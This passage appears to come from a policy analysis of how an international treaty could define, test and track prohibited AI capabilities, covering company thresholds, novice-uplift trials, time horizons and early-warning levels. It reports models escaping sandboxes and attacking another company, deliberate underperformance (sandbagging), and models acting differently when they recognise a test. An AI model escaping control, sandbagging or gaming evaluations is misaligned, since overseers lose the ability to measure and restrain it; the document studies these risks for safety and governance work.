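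Testing permitted models would replace some of this argument with measurement. The draft allows the technical body to test models trained within the limits and use the results to revise the thresholds, although it gives no formula. The adjustment Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest could supply one. If a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP matched the base-year performance of models trained with 10^24, the parties would halve the cap. Such tests would measure progress at the scale the treaty allows, unlike estimates from frontier models. They could also detect improvements in prompting, which can make an old model more capable without further training.

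But a test can reveal a large advance only after somebody has trained the model, so lowering the cap in response would stop only later models. Proving that every copy of a model has been deleted is an unsolved problem, according to Barnett's 2026 paper, and the leading open models take up only about a terabyte. The draft lets the technical body request tests of early versions during training, and it could reduce this danger by running those tests and pausing training if the results were worrying.

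The results would also depend heavily on whose models the body tested. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency can get up to 186 times as much from their compute as models at the 10th. If only mediocre developers trained near the cap, the tests would understate what a skilled team could do there. A company that wanted to keep the cap high could also leave its best methods out of the models it declared. But if developers trained their models on the test questions, progress would look faster than it was, and the parties would cut the cap too far.

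The draft also restricts declared runs above 10^22 FLOP to a list of approved techniques, so tests of the resulting models would mostly measure progress in methods the parties already know about. A secret project would have no reason to limit itself to the list. The parties would therefore need to set the cap lower than the test results alone suggested, and they would still have to estimate how much lower.

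## Defining a prohibited capability so that a test can decide it

A capability ceiling doesn't have to move as algorithms improve, but it is hard to define. Most governments would agree to prohibit AI that helps people build biological weapons. But a strict reader could apply those words to a model that explains how viruses spread, while a lenient reader could apply them only to a model that designs a weapon unaided. A stocktake works only if both readers reach the same verdict on the same model.

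### Red lines in words

Two non-profit groups launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, and more than 300 prominent figures have backed it. The call urges governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". By early December 2026, no group of countries had adopted a capability ceiling.

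The campaign endorses no particular red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Its examples leave much to define. One would prohibit deploying AI systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction", but a chemistry textbook also does this in some sense. Another would prohibit systems capable of "replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". If a company authorises its model to improve the next one, it may have complied, or it may have broken the rule by building a system that could do the same thing without permission. Testing the model's ability can't settle which reading is right.

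The organisers report that the same six areas of risk, including weapons and loss of control, came up independently at each of their workshops, so agreement on the harms may be fairly easy to get. The World Economic Forum (2025) wants a red line to be both measurable and obviously unacceptable, and it is hard to find one that meets both conditions. Starting a pandemic is obviously unacceptable, but a test cannot involve actually starting one, and a high score on a biology exam is measurable but harmless.

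The Forum also writes about behaviour, which differs from ability. A model that always refuses to discuss weapons does not cross a red line on behaviour but could still exceed a capability ceiling, because someone might find a way round the refusals.

### Six steps to a test

The table shows how to turn two written prohibitions into tests. The numbers are invented, except for the cost limit and the 2021 comparison, which come from company thresholds.

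| Step | Automating AI research | Helping towards a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Name the harm | AI advances faster than people can oversee it | An attack that kills thousands of people |
| Name the ability | Replacing a leading company's research staff at no more than five times their cost | Enabling people with basic scientific training to do what they couldn't with the tools of 2021 |
| Choose the tasks | 40 unpublished projects that each took skilled staff about a month | Harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills, done by volunteers with and without the model |
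| Fix the effort and tools | The best available agent software and a set budget per project | A version of the model that doesn't refuse, with equal time and training for both groups |
| Set the pass mark | Matching the staff's results on at least 20 projects | Volunteers with the model succeed at least twice as often as those without |
| Say who decides | A panel appointed by the parties, which also picks the projects | A panel appointed by the parties, with clearance to see secret results |

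For biological weapons, the parties could copy an existing definition of harm, such as the one in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Automated research causes harm less directly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes it partly because faster AI progress could quickly bring on all the other dangers. Negotiators would have to decide what rate of progress is too fast, and a casualty figure wouldn't help them do that.

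The definition needs a baseline, since an assessor can't say how much a model helps a novice without knowing what the novice could do before. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023. If assessors instead compared each model only with the one before it, a series of small improvements could make novices dangerous without any single model giving them substantial help.

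Choosing the tasks probably takes the most judgement. OpenAI tests whether a model can help solve laboratory problems and whether it can use relevant tools, such as those for ordering materials online. A model might do well on these tests and still not help a novice enough to finish the laboratory work. Tasks that test AI research can be much closer to the real work, but they tend to be projects with a clear score, such as making a program run faster. Deciding which question to study is harder to score, and may be the last part of the job that AI takes over.

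Elicitation is easier to specify, but any specification goes out of date. Anthropic's early policy set aside 1% of compute for it and required a sixfold safety buffer. In October 2024, the company replaced these figures with a general duty to match the effort it expected from attackers, because it had found that specific methods could become outdated. OpenAI asks for tests with the strongest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). It would also fine-tune the model if it planned to release the weights. A stocktake needs comparable results more than a company does, so the parties should fix the amounts in an annex and revise it between meetings.

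Luck can decide whether a model near the pass mark passes. Suppose a model would succeed on 45% of all projects of the kind in the table. It would still reach the pass mark of 20 out of 40 about three times in ten, and two panels that each drew their own 40 projects would reach different verdicts more than four times in ten. With 400 projects and a pass mark of 200, the model would pass only about one time in 40, but 400 unpublished month-long projects would be hard to find and expensive to run.

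### How three companies define automated research

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies pledged to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. Most of the resulting thresholds are triggers that oblige a company to add safeguards. OpenAI's Critical level comes closest to a ceiling, because the company is to halt development there until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate. Anthropic says that a developer that reaches Anthropic's thresholds should make a "strong argument" that catastrophe won't become significantly more likely. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, this is now a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following it if other developers don't.

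All three leading companies have a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers its threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold crossed if the rate of AI progress doubles, automation is a plausible cause, and further acceleration seems likely. OpenAI's Critical level requires either "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress and another for a model that can fully automate any Google team working on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

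The table applies Anthropic's and OpenAI's wording to four invented cases.

| Case | Anthropic's threshold | OpenAI's Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| AI triples the rate of progress for a year | Crossed, if further acceleration looks likely | Not crossed on speed, which needs a fivefold gain |
| AI could replace all research staff at ten times their cost | Not crossed on replacement | Possibly crossed, since the wording has no cost limit |
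| Progress is steady but would have slowed sharply without AI | Not crossed on speed | Not crossed on speed |
| Progress runs at five times the 2024 rate for three months | Probably crossed, if staff expect it to continue | Depends on the meaning of "several months" |

Two assessors using different companies' definitions would therefore disagree over a wide range of cases. DeepMind's "substantially" probably covers a tripling, but DeepMind doesn't define it with a number.

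Two assessors using the same definition would agree on extreme cases and often disagree on close ones. They would first have to measure the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress fits two years of growth into one, so effective compute grows about 81-fold, but an assessor who doubled nine would expect 18-fold. OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation, which doesn't tell an assessor how to recognise an equal step between later models.

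*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes this criticism and adds that the threshold comes too late. Six months at five times the old rate is two and a half years of progress, which the post rounds up to three. Instead, it proposes halting when a model can complete tasks that take a person two months, about the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference. The two-month figure is somewhat arbitrary, as the post notes, but two assessors could at least apply it to the same test results.

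Anthropic revised its own threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Frequent revision is sensible for a company that is still learning, but in a stocktake it would make verdicts hard to compare from one meeting to the next.

The companies' definitions are closer on biological weapons. Anthropic refers to significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, and OpenAI's High level refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" for anyone with a basic relevant background. Assessors would probably recruit similar volunteers to test either definition. They could still disagree about how much help is significant or meaningful, which is why the invented test above requires the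 success rate to double.

Each company's leaders make the decision. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, have the final word on risk assessments, although the board and a separate trust must also approve some of them. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group weighs the test results with other evidence and makes a recommendation to the leadership. Outside reviewers can criticise these decisions but can't overturn them. According to the post on OpenAI's red line, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an external evaluator when the company assessed GPT-5.5. A country shouldn't have that much control over a verdict on its own pledge. Lifland and colleagues would have independent risk assessors decide, while the red lines campaign suggests a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

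### A disputed verdict

In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped the company's systems through a previously unknown flaw and attacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also covers a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

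Outside experts disagreed about whether the incident met that published definition. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if it didn't, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked. Another expert suggested that a model might have to find a worse flaw, one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core. The part of the definition about flaws supports this stricter reading, since one attack doesn't show that a model can break into many systems. Wildeford's case is stronger under the part about new kinds of attack.

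OpenAI took several weeks to decide whether its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule this out and was pausing internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, after more tests, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI then set out stronger safeguards for releasing Astra.

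Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework by mid-August. The company had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, so this wasn't necessarily an attempt to change the threshold. An international agreement would still need to stop a party from changing a definition while its own model was under assessment. It would also need a rule for the weeks when a party "cannot rule out" that its model has the prohibited capability.

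### What a failed attempt proves

Suppose a model tries a prohibited task 20 times and fails every time. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)^20. The highest success rate that fits this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes that chance 5%:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

The test therefore can't rule out a success rate of nearly 14%. At that rate, someone making five attempts would be more likely than not to succeed at least once.

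| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one success in five attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 78% |
| 20 | 14% | 53% |
| 59 | 5% | 22% |
| 299 | 1% | 5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Even a 1% success rate may be too high for a weapon, because if a thousand people each tried once, some would almost certainly succeed. But if each attempt requires a volunteer in a laboratory, even 299 attempts would be a very large trial. One confirmed success is far more informative than one failure, because it proves that the model can do the task at least sometimes.

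Repeated attempts are often not independent. If all 20 use the same badly written instructions, they may fail for the same reason and provide little more evidence than one attempt. A single failure rules out only success rates above 95%.

The calculation also applies only to the effort and tools used in the test. OpenAI treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use, because people keep finding better ways to use existing models. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. More attempts wouldn't correct either problem. For sandbagging, OpenAI uses elicitation that overcomes it or assumes a cautiously high estimate of the model's true performance.

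The parties should require the developer to show that its model is below the ceiling. If reviewers had to prove that the model exceeded it, the developer that tested least would be the least likely to be found in breach. With a ceiling of a 10% success rate, 20 independent attempts that all failed wouldn't be enough to show with 95% confidence that the model is below it, but 29 would. The developer would also have to show that it had tried hard to make the model succeed. Tests of easier tasks could add evidence by showing how far below the ceiling the model is.

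### OpenAI's proposal of 30 November

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposes a much broader ceiling. The company wants to keep building smarter AI but thinks people should decide how far it may surpass them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, gives the reason that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This ceiling goes further than the company's Critical levels, which cover particular dangers and allow development to continue once safeguards are good enough.

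The proposal's first principle is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second principle is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. The first threshold would depend on monitorability, meaning whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

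Altman and Brockman argue that the rules need to be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They write that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training sandbox (a closed-off environment for running models safely), and that the pause hurt the company's competitive position. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

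In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because a limit that moves can still restrict a company if somebody else decides when it moves. So far, though, OpenAI has named a harm and suggested a measure, but hasn't supplied the tasks, the elicitation rules, a pass mark or anyone to decide.

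The phrase "relative to people" also needs a definition. Models could be compared with an average adult, a leading scientist or a team of scientists, working with or without AI tools. If those people are allowed to use the best AI available, every better model also raises human performance, so the limit rises with the technology it is supposed to restrain. An agreement could avoid this by comparing models with people who use the tools of a fixed year, as the companies do in their biology thresholds.

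Monitorability might be the easiest part to turn into a test. Assessors could instruct a model to hide forbidden actions in ordinary work and count how often the monitors caught them. The result would depend on the monitors as well as the model, so a company could pass by improving its oversight without limiting its models' capabilities. OpenAI would presumably welcome that. But a model could also become harder to monitor without becoming more capable, for instance by no longer writing out its reasoning. A monitorability test and a perplexity score could then give different results for whether a model had reached the first threshold.

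### Whether intelligence is one quantity

A limit on how smart AI may become assumes that smartness comes in amounts. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, argues that nobody has established this. Brock relies on the psychologist Joel Michell, who held that something is a quantity only if its amounts can be added as well as ranked. Length qualifies, because two one-metre rods make two metres. An IQ score only ranks a person relative to others, so someone with a score of 140 doesn't have twice the intelligence of someone with 70. The Mohs scale likewise only ranks minerals by hardness. Topaz, corundum and diamond are each one step apart, but corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, and diamond is about four times as hard as corundum.

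The best reply is that a ceiling only requires capabilities to be ranked. A rule against minerals harder than topaz would work on the Mohs scale, even though the scale's steps are unequal. To address whether different mental abilities can share one ranking, Brock cites the psychologist Charles Spearman, who found in 1904 that children's scores on different kinds of mental test tended to rise and fall together. Spearman inferred that the abilities had something in common. If AI models' abilities also rise together, a single score could rank the models reasonably well.

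This reply works for deciding whether a model is over a line, but it doesn't justify every use of a general score. Saying that AI should be no more than twice as smart as people, or limiting how much smarter models may become each year, would require a score that measures amounts. Spearman's pattern also came from children, whose abilities nobody had chosen separately. A developer can choose which abilities to train, so a model trained only on virology could have a modest general score and one very dangerous skill.

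Brock's objection is therefore a bigger problem for OpenAI's general limit than for a ceiling on a named ability. A panel can determine whether volunteers succeed twice as often with a model's help without defining intelligence. But the parties would need a separate test for each danger they wanted to cover.

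## Measuring the distance to a prohibited capability

Finding that models are under the ceiling doesn't show whether their capabilities are static or about to exceed it, so a stocktake also needs a figure that changes as they get closer.

Companies already judge this distance, but mostly in words. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, the safety document released with the model in June 2026, Anthropic placed the model "near the border" of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses that threshold if it can substitute for the few specialists able to develop such weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, concluded "with some uncertainty" that the newer model also fell short. Both judgements may be right, but a reviewer couldn't use them to work out how much closer the models had come to the threshold between June and September,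 or whether another company's model was closer.

Reviewers could measure how many parts of a prohibited task a model can do, how it compares with human experts, how much it helps novices, or how soon it is likely to reach the prohibited capability.

### Passing the parts of a task

*RepliBench*, a set of tests from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures whether a model could copy itself across the internet without help. The institute split this ability into parts, such as passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

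AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI normally runs each test ten times per model, but it calculates the standard error from the spread between tests. With 11 tests, that error could be as large as 15 percentage points if a model always passed some tests and always failed the rest.

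A score of 60% doesn't mean a model is 60% of the way to copying itself. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, which come early in the process. They struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to those machines. The tests also simplify the real actions. A real attempt would require completing all of these steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

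### Why counting completed steps misleads

Suppose a prohibited task has eight steps, and a model must get every one right. If success at each step is independent of the others, the chance of completing the whole task is the product of the eight success rates:

chance of completing the task = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈

| Success rate at each step | Average step score | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
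| 50% at all eight | 50% | 0.4% |
| 80% at all eight | 80% | 17% |
| 90% at all eight | 90% | 43% |
| 95% at all eight | 95% | 66% |
| 95% at seven, 10% at one | 84% | 7% |
| 100% at seven, 0% at one | 88% | 0% |

The average step score can make a model look closer to the ceiling than it is, or further away. On an eight-step task, a model that does seven steps perfectly and can't do the eighth scores 88% but never finishes. If the ceiling is a 10% chance of completing the task, a model that succeeds 75% of the time at every step has already reached it, even though it seems to have a quarter of the way left.

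The completion rate alone isn't a good measure of distance either, because it barely moves at first. Raising the success rate on every step from 50% to 60% lifts the completion rate from 0.4% to 1.7%, while going from 80% to 90% on every step lifts it from 17% to 43%. Reviewers who tracked only the completion rate would see almost no change for years and then a sudden jump. They would learn more from the success rate for each step, especially the weakest, along with some attempts at the whole task.

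Attempts at the whole task also show whether a model can recover from its mistakes. If a model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time notices every failure and gets one retry, its success rate per step rises to 96% and its chance of finishing the task rises from 17% to 72%. Anthropic cites poor recovery from critical errors as one reason for placing Mythos 5 below its weapons threshold. Better recovery, or a human partner who can do the one step the model can't, could close the distance much faster than the scores on separate steps would suggest.

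The formula gives only a rough estimate, because failures may not be independent. If a model fails all eight steps in the same attempts, its completion rate could be close to 80%. AISI's cyber range, a mock computer network with nine targets for an attacker to reach in turn, is an example of the limits of testing steps separately. AISI published results for the first three targets, each attempted in isolation. Models increasingly reached the easiest but seldom the other two, and we can't tell from these results how often a model would get through all nine.

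Marking schemes also introduce errors. On one long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below the 0.81 of an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps the markers reward, and doesn't think the newer model is less able. A stocktake that relied on this score would have recorded a small move away from the capability ceiling.

### Comparing models with experts

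The best human performance gives a natural scale for tasks that people already do. Anthropic used this scale in its June system card for a biological design test run with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. The model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from an undisclosed experiment. It must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score as high as possible.

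Dyno had given the same challenge to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology, who were to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Each model made eight attempts, with limits of two hours of tool use and a million tokens. Anthropic set two thresholds in advance, the 75th percentile of the human scores and the best human score.

On average, Mythos 5 passed the first mark for both design and prediction, and its predictions also beat the 90th-percentile human. One of its eight designs beat the best person's. Its design scores varied more between attempts than Mythos Preview's, so its average over eight attempts is fairly uncertain. The sequences were unpublished, so the answers are unlikely to have been in the model's training data. Anthropic calls the test "necessary but insufficient" as a sign that a model can design new biological sequences.

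A comparison with experts becomes less informative once models overtake them. On AISI's open-ended biology questions, people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38%. The best models passed that level in 2024 and scored roughly 61% in 2025, about 60% higher than the experts. Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on a set of virology questions where experts averaged 0.221. Models had already passed experts by these measures, but answering questions is only part of a specialist's job, and Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 couldn't replace most world-class specialists.

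Anthropic's strongest evidence that the threshold was near came from a trial that more closely resembled the real work. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to plan a defence of rice crops against an engineered fungus. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Two of the three pairs with a generalist biologist beat all three with a plant disease specialist. But with only six pairs, and none working without the model, the trial can't show how much of the specialists' advantage the model removed.

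### Measuring the help given to novices

If the ceiling concerns what a model enables people to do, the most direct measure is a controlled trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public one in a working laboratory. The researchers randomly split 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups of about equal size. One group had only the internet, and the other also had leading language models with their safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone and without instructions on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They also had to work out which materials to ask for.

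The main measure was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). A later analysis that pooled results across tasks estimated that the models raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold (interval 0.74 to 2.62).

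If the ceiling were a doubling of novices' success, as in the invented biology test described earlier, this trial couldn't show whether the models had crossed it, let alone how far away they were. Both intervals run from a reduction in success to more than a doubling. Researchers would need about 300 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

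The people with language models did get further. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across four tasks, and the language model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The exception was the final step of molecular cloning, where models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. A reviewer would therefore have found a consistent benefit from AI by counting steps, but none by counting finished workflows. Completing more steps may be an early sign of finishing more workflows, since people who get further are more likely to finish eventually, but the trial ended too soon to find out.

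Studies of written plans show larger effects. AISI found that people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus when they used a frontier model, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rate rose by a smaller factor than the odds. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54% in the other group, less than three times as many. Someone would also have to be able to carry out the plan.

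Computer-based trials are cheaper to repeat with each new model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested two groups of novices on eight sets of biology questions and tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific and programming backgrounds did the longer coding tasks, usually one each. This design can't measure manual skills such as keeping cells alive, where many novices fail.

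Laboratory trials are the best evidence on biological ceilings, but their results arrive late. Hong and colleagues began their trial in June 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time companies had released newer models. A stocktake could include a large laboratory trial every year or two and computer-based tests in between, with the test results adjusted for the gap between planning an experiment and doing it.

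### Projecting when a model will cross

The parties could also express distance as time. If a measure doubles every D months, then

months until crossing = D × log₂(ceiling ÷ current level)

AISI measured the length of cyber task that models complete half the time, using expert estimates of how long each task would take a skilled person. That length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. If the ceiling were a 40-hour task, models starting from one hour in mid-2025 would need 5.3 doublings and would reach the ceiling in early 2029. But AISI describes eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time. If the doubling time were four months, models would reach the ceiling in spring 2027.

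Uncertainty about the current level also affects the projected crossing date. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR put an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more on this kind of scale in March 2026, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The ends of that interval are 2.7 doublings apart, so with an eight-month doubling time the date could move by almost two years, even if everyone agreed on the trend and the ceiling.

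By June, METR (2026) had tried Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that it couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Without that limit, nobody can calculate the earliest plausible crossing date from the test. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on weaknesses it had observed, such as poor choices about which measures of success to pursue, and partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

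METR (2026) found that a later model, Mythos 5.2, was substantially better than Mythos 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought full automation of AI research was unlikely but was uncertain. Anthropic had the chance to edit the summary before METR approved the final text, and the people running a stocktake would probably want to avoid that arrangement.

Projections also assume that the trend will continue. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which proposes a limit based on the rate of capability progress, points out that developers achieve each model's gains before that model is available to help with research. A trend fitted to past models therefore leaves out any help the newest one will provide. This is a serious problem for a ceiling on automated AI research, because progress should speed up as models approach the ceiling. The parties should treat a projected date as the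 latest in a range and plan for the earliest date the evidence allows.

### Setting an early-warning level

Models keep improving between tests, so the parties need a warning before a model reaches the ceiling. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls this warning an alert threshold. Google intends it to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The April 2026 version adds "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant risks below the critical levels.

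Google says it may test more often or change its alert thresholds if progress makes its safety buffer inadequate, but it doesn't give the buffer's size. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored nearly identical wording in an earlier version at 10% for evaluation frequency, because Google hadn't explained what the buffer was or how it determined when to test.

A buffer can have a size if the parties know roughly how fast the measure grows. Suppose it doubles every D months, tests take place every T months, and it takes another R months to run a test and stop development. If the test understates a model's ability by a factor of u, the parties should set the warning at

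warning level = ceiling ÷ (u × 2^((T + R) ÷ D))

The table assumes that the tests are accurate (u = 1) and that testing and stopping take two months.

| Time between tests | Warning level if ability doubles every 8 months | Warning level if ability doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 65% of the ceiling | 42% |
| 6 months | 50% | 25% |
| 12 months | 30% | 9% |
| 24 months | 11% | 1% |

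For example, if the ceiling is a 40-hour task and ability doubles every eight months, parties that test every six months should act when models reach 20 hours. If tests measure only half of a model's ability, the parties should act at a measured 10 hours. With tests every two years and a four-month doubling time, the warning level would be about 26 minutes, which today's models passed long ago. Tests therefore have to be much more frequent than the stocktake meetings.

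The formula suits measures that grow by doubling, such as task length. For the eight-step task, the parties would do better to base the warning on the success rate at each step. If that rate could rise from 80% to 90% between tests, the chance of completing the task could rise from 17% to 43%, so with a ceiling of 40%, the warning would have to be set below 17%.

Tests can follow the calendar or the growth of compute. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, aimed for a test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a sixfold increase takes about ten months. Testing by compute makes tests more frequent when training speeds up. But it misses gains from new tools, and estimates of effective compute vary widely, so the parties should test at a set date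 or a set increase in compute, whichever comes first.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing models at the critical level and within a margin of it, and agreeing on thresholds before the evaluation begins. Google's approach is looser because the company may raise an alert threshold if a model reaches it but seems distant from the critical level. False alarms will happen, so somebody needs the power to raise thresholds, but in a stocktake it should belong to the assessment panel. Otherwise a party could respond to every warning by raising the threshold.

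A sudden change in the results should also lead to more testing. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) considers a case in which new tests find much faster growth than earlier ones did. Either progress has sped up or the earlier tests underestimated the danger. The parties wouldn't know which at first, but the earlier distance estimates would be unreliable either way.

### Why the real distance may be shorter

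Every measure based on directly testing a model depends on how well the testers use it. After AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions, tools and software around one leading model, the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved set-up also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that the ordinary one needed. AISI acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do, because it often can't fine-tune them and doesn't give them as much compute as they could use.

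An error of ten percentage points can be small or large, depending on where the ceiling is. If a similar effort raised the success rate at each of a task's eight steps from 80% to 90%, the chance of finishing the task would more than double.

A model's performance can also improve after it is tested. On SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, AISI compared models in a basic set-up with the best agents that outside developers had built around them. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better software raised the average success rate by almost 40%. New models in the basic set-up generally didn't catch up with the previous generation's best agents, so better software generally improved results at least as much as a new generation of models did. The gap has since narrowed, although AISI can't say whether this will last.

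Extra time and examples also improve performance. When Anthropic gave models eight reports from earlier attempts at the RNA task, twice the tokens and a 24-hour limit, the most recent models improved on almost every measure. Further training can make a bigger difference. AISI found that small open models trained specifically to persuade people could rival much larger ones. A country might therefore report that a model is well below the ceiling when somebody else could bring it close with modest effort, especially if the weights were public.

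The parties could reduce this error by testing each model with several budgets and publishing all the scores. If a model's score is still rising at the largest budget, the measured distance is only an upper limit. The parties should also retest some older models whenever the tools improve. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that better software may raise older models' scores too, which would change the baseline trend. Without retesting, reviewers could mistake better software for faster progress in the models.

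A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) analyses Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 and highlights a measure based on the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little or no indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, and the audit examined conduct more than ability. The 43% figure therefore can't be used to correct the measured distance to a prohibited capability, but it is high enough that the parties should ask for a correction.

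Deliberate underperformance would do the most damage, because a model could appear to stay below the ceiling while it improved. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts from its own tests and found no model reasoning about underperforming on purpose, though the search covered only what models wrote down. In a few cases, models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. AISI has confirmed that models can underperform subtly when told to, including open models several generations behind the frontier. Its detection methods became less accurate on a harder task with a larger model.

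Training can produce a milder form of the problem. Anthropic tests for weapons-related skills using a version of the model with its safeguards removed. That version of Mythos 5 still showed some tendency to consider refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of harmful biology tasks. Anthropic doesn't think this changed its conclusions, which seems reasonable for a small fraction, but such errors matter more when a model is judged "near the border" than when it is judged "far below". The parties should require a second round of tests, with stronger elicitation, for any model that close.

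## Using task time horizons as the yardstick

A time horizon converts a model's test results into a length of human working time. Parties could set a capability ceiling in the same unit, for example at tasks that take a person a month, and see how far below it each country's best model is. METR introduced the measure in March 2025.

### How METR calculates a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Converting data from one format to another by working out the rules from examples takes about an hour, and making a trading program run 30 times faster takes eight hours. A computer scores every task.

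Next, the researchers timed professionals with about five years' experience, who made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that reduces the effect of one very slow person. For example, times of one, two and four hours give a length of two hours. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human timings.

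Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers counted an attempt as a success if it reached a human-level score. Finally, they fitted a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

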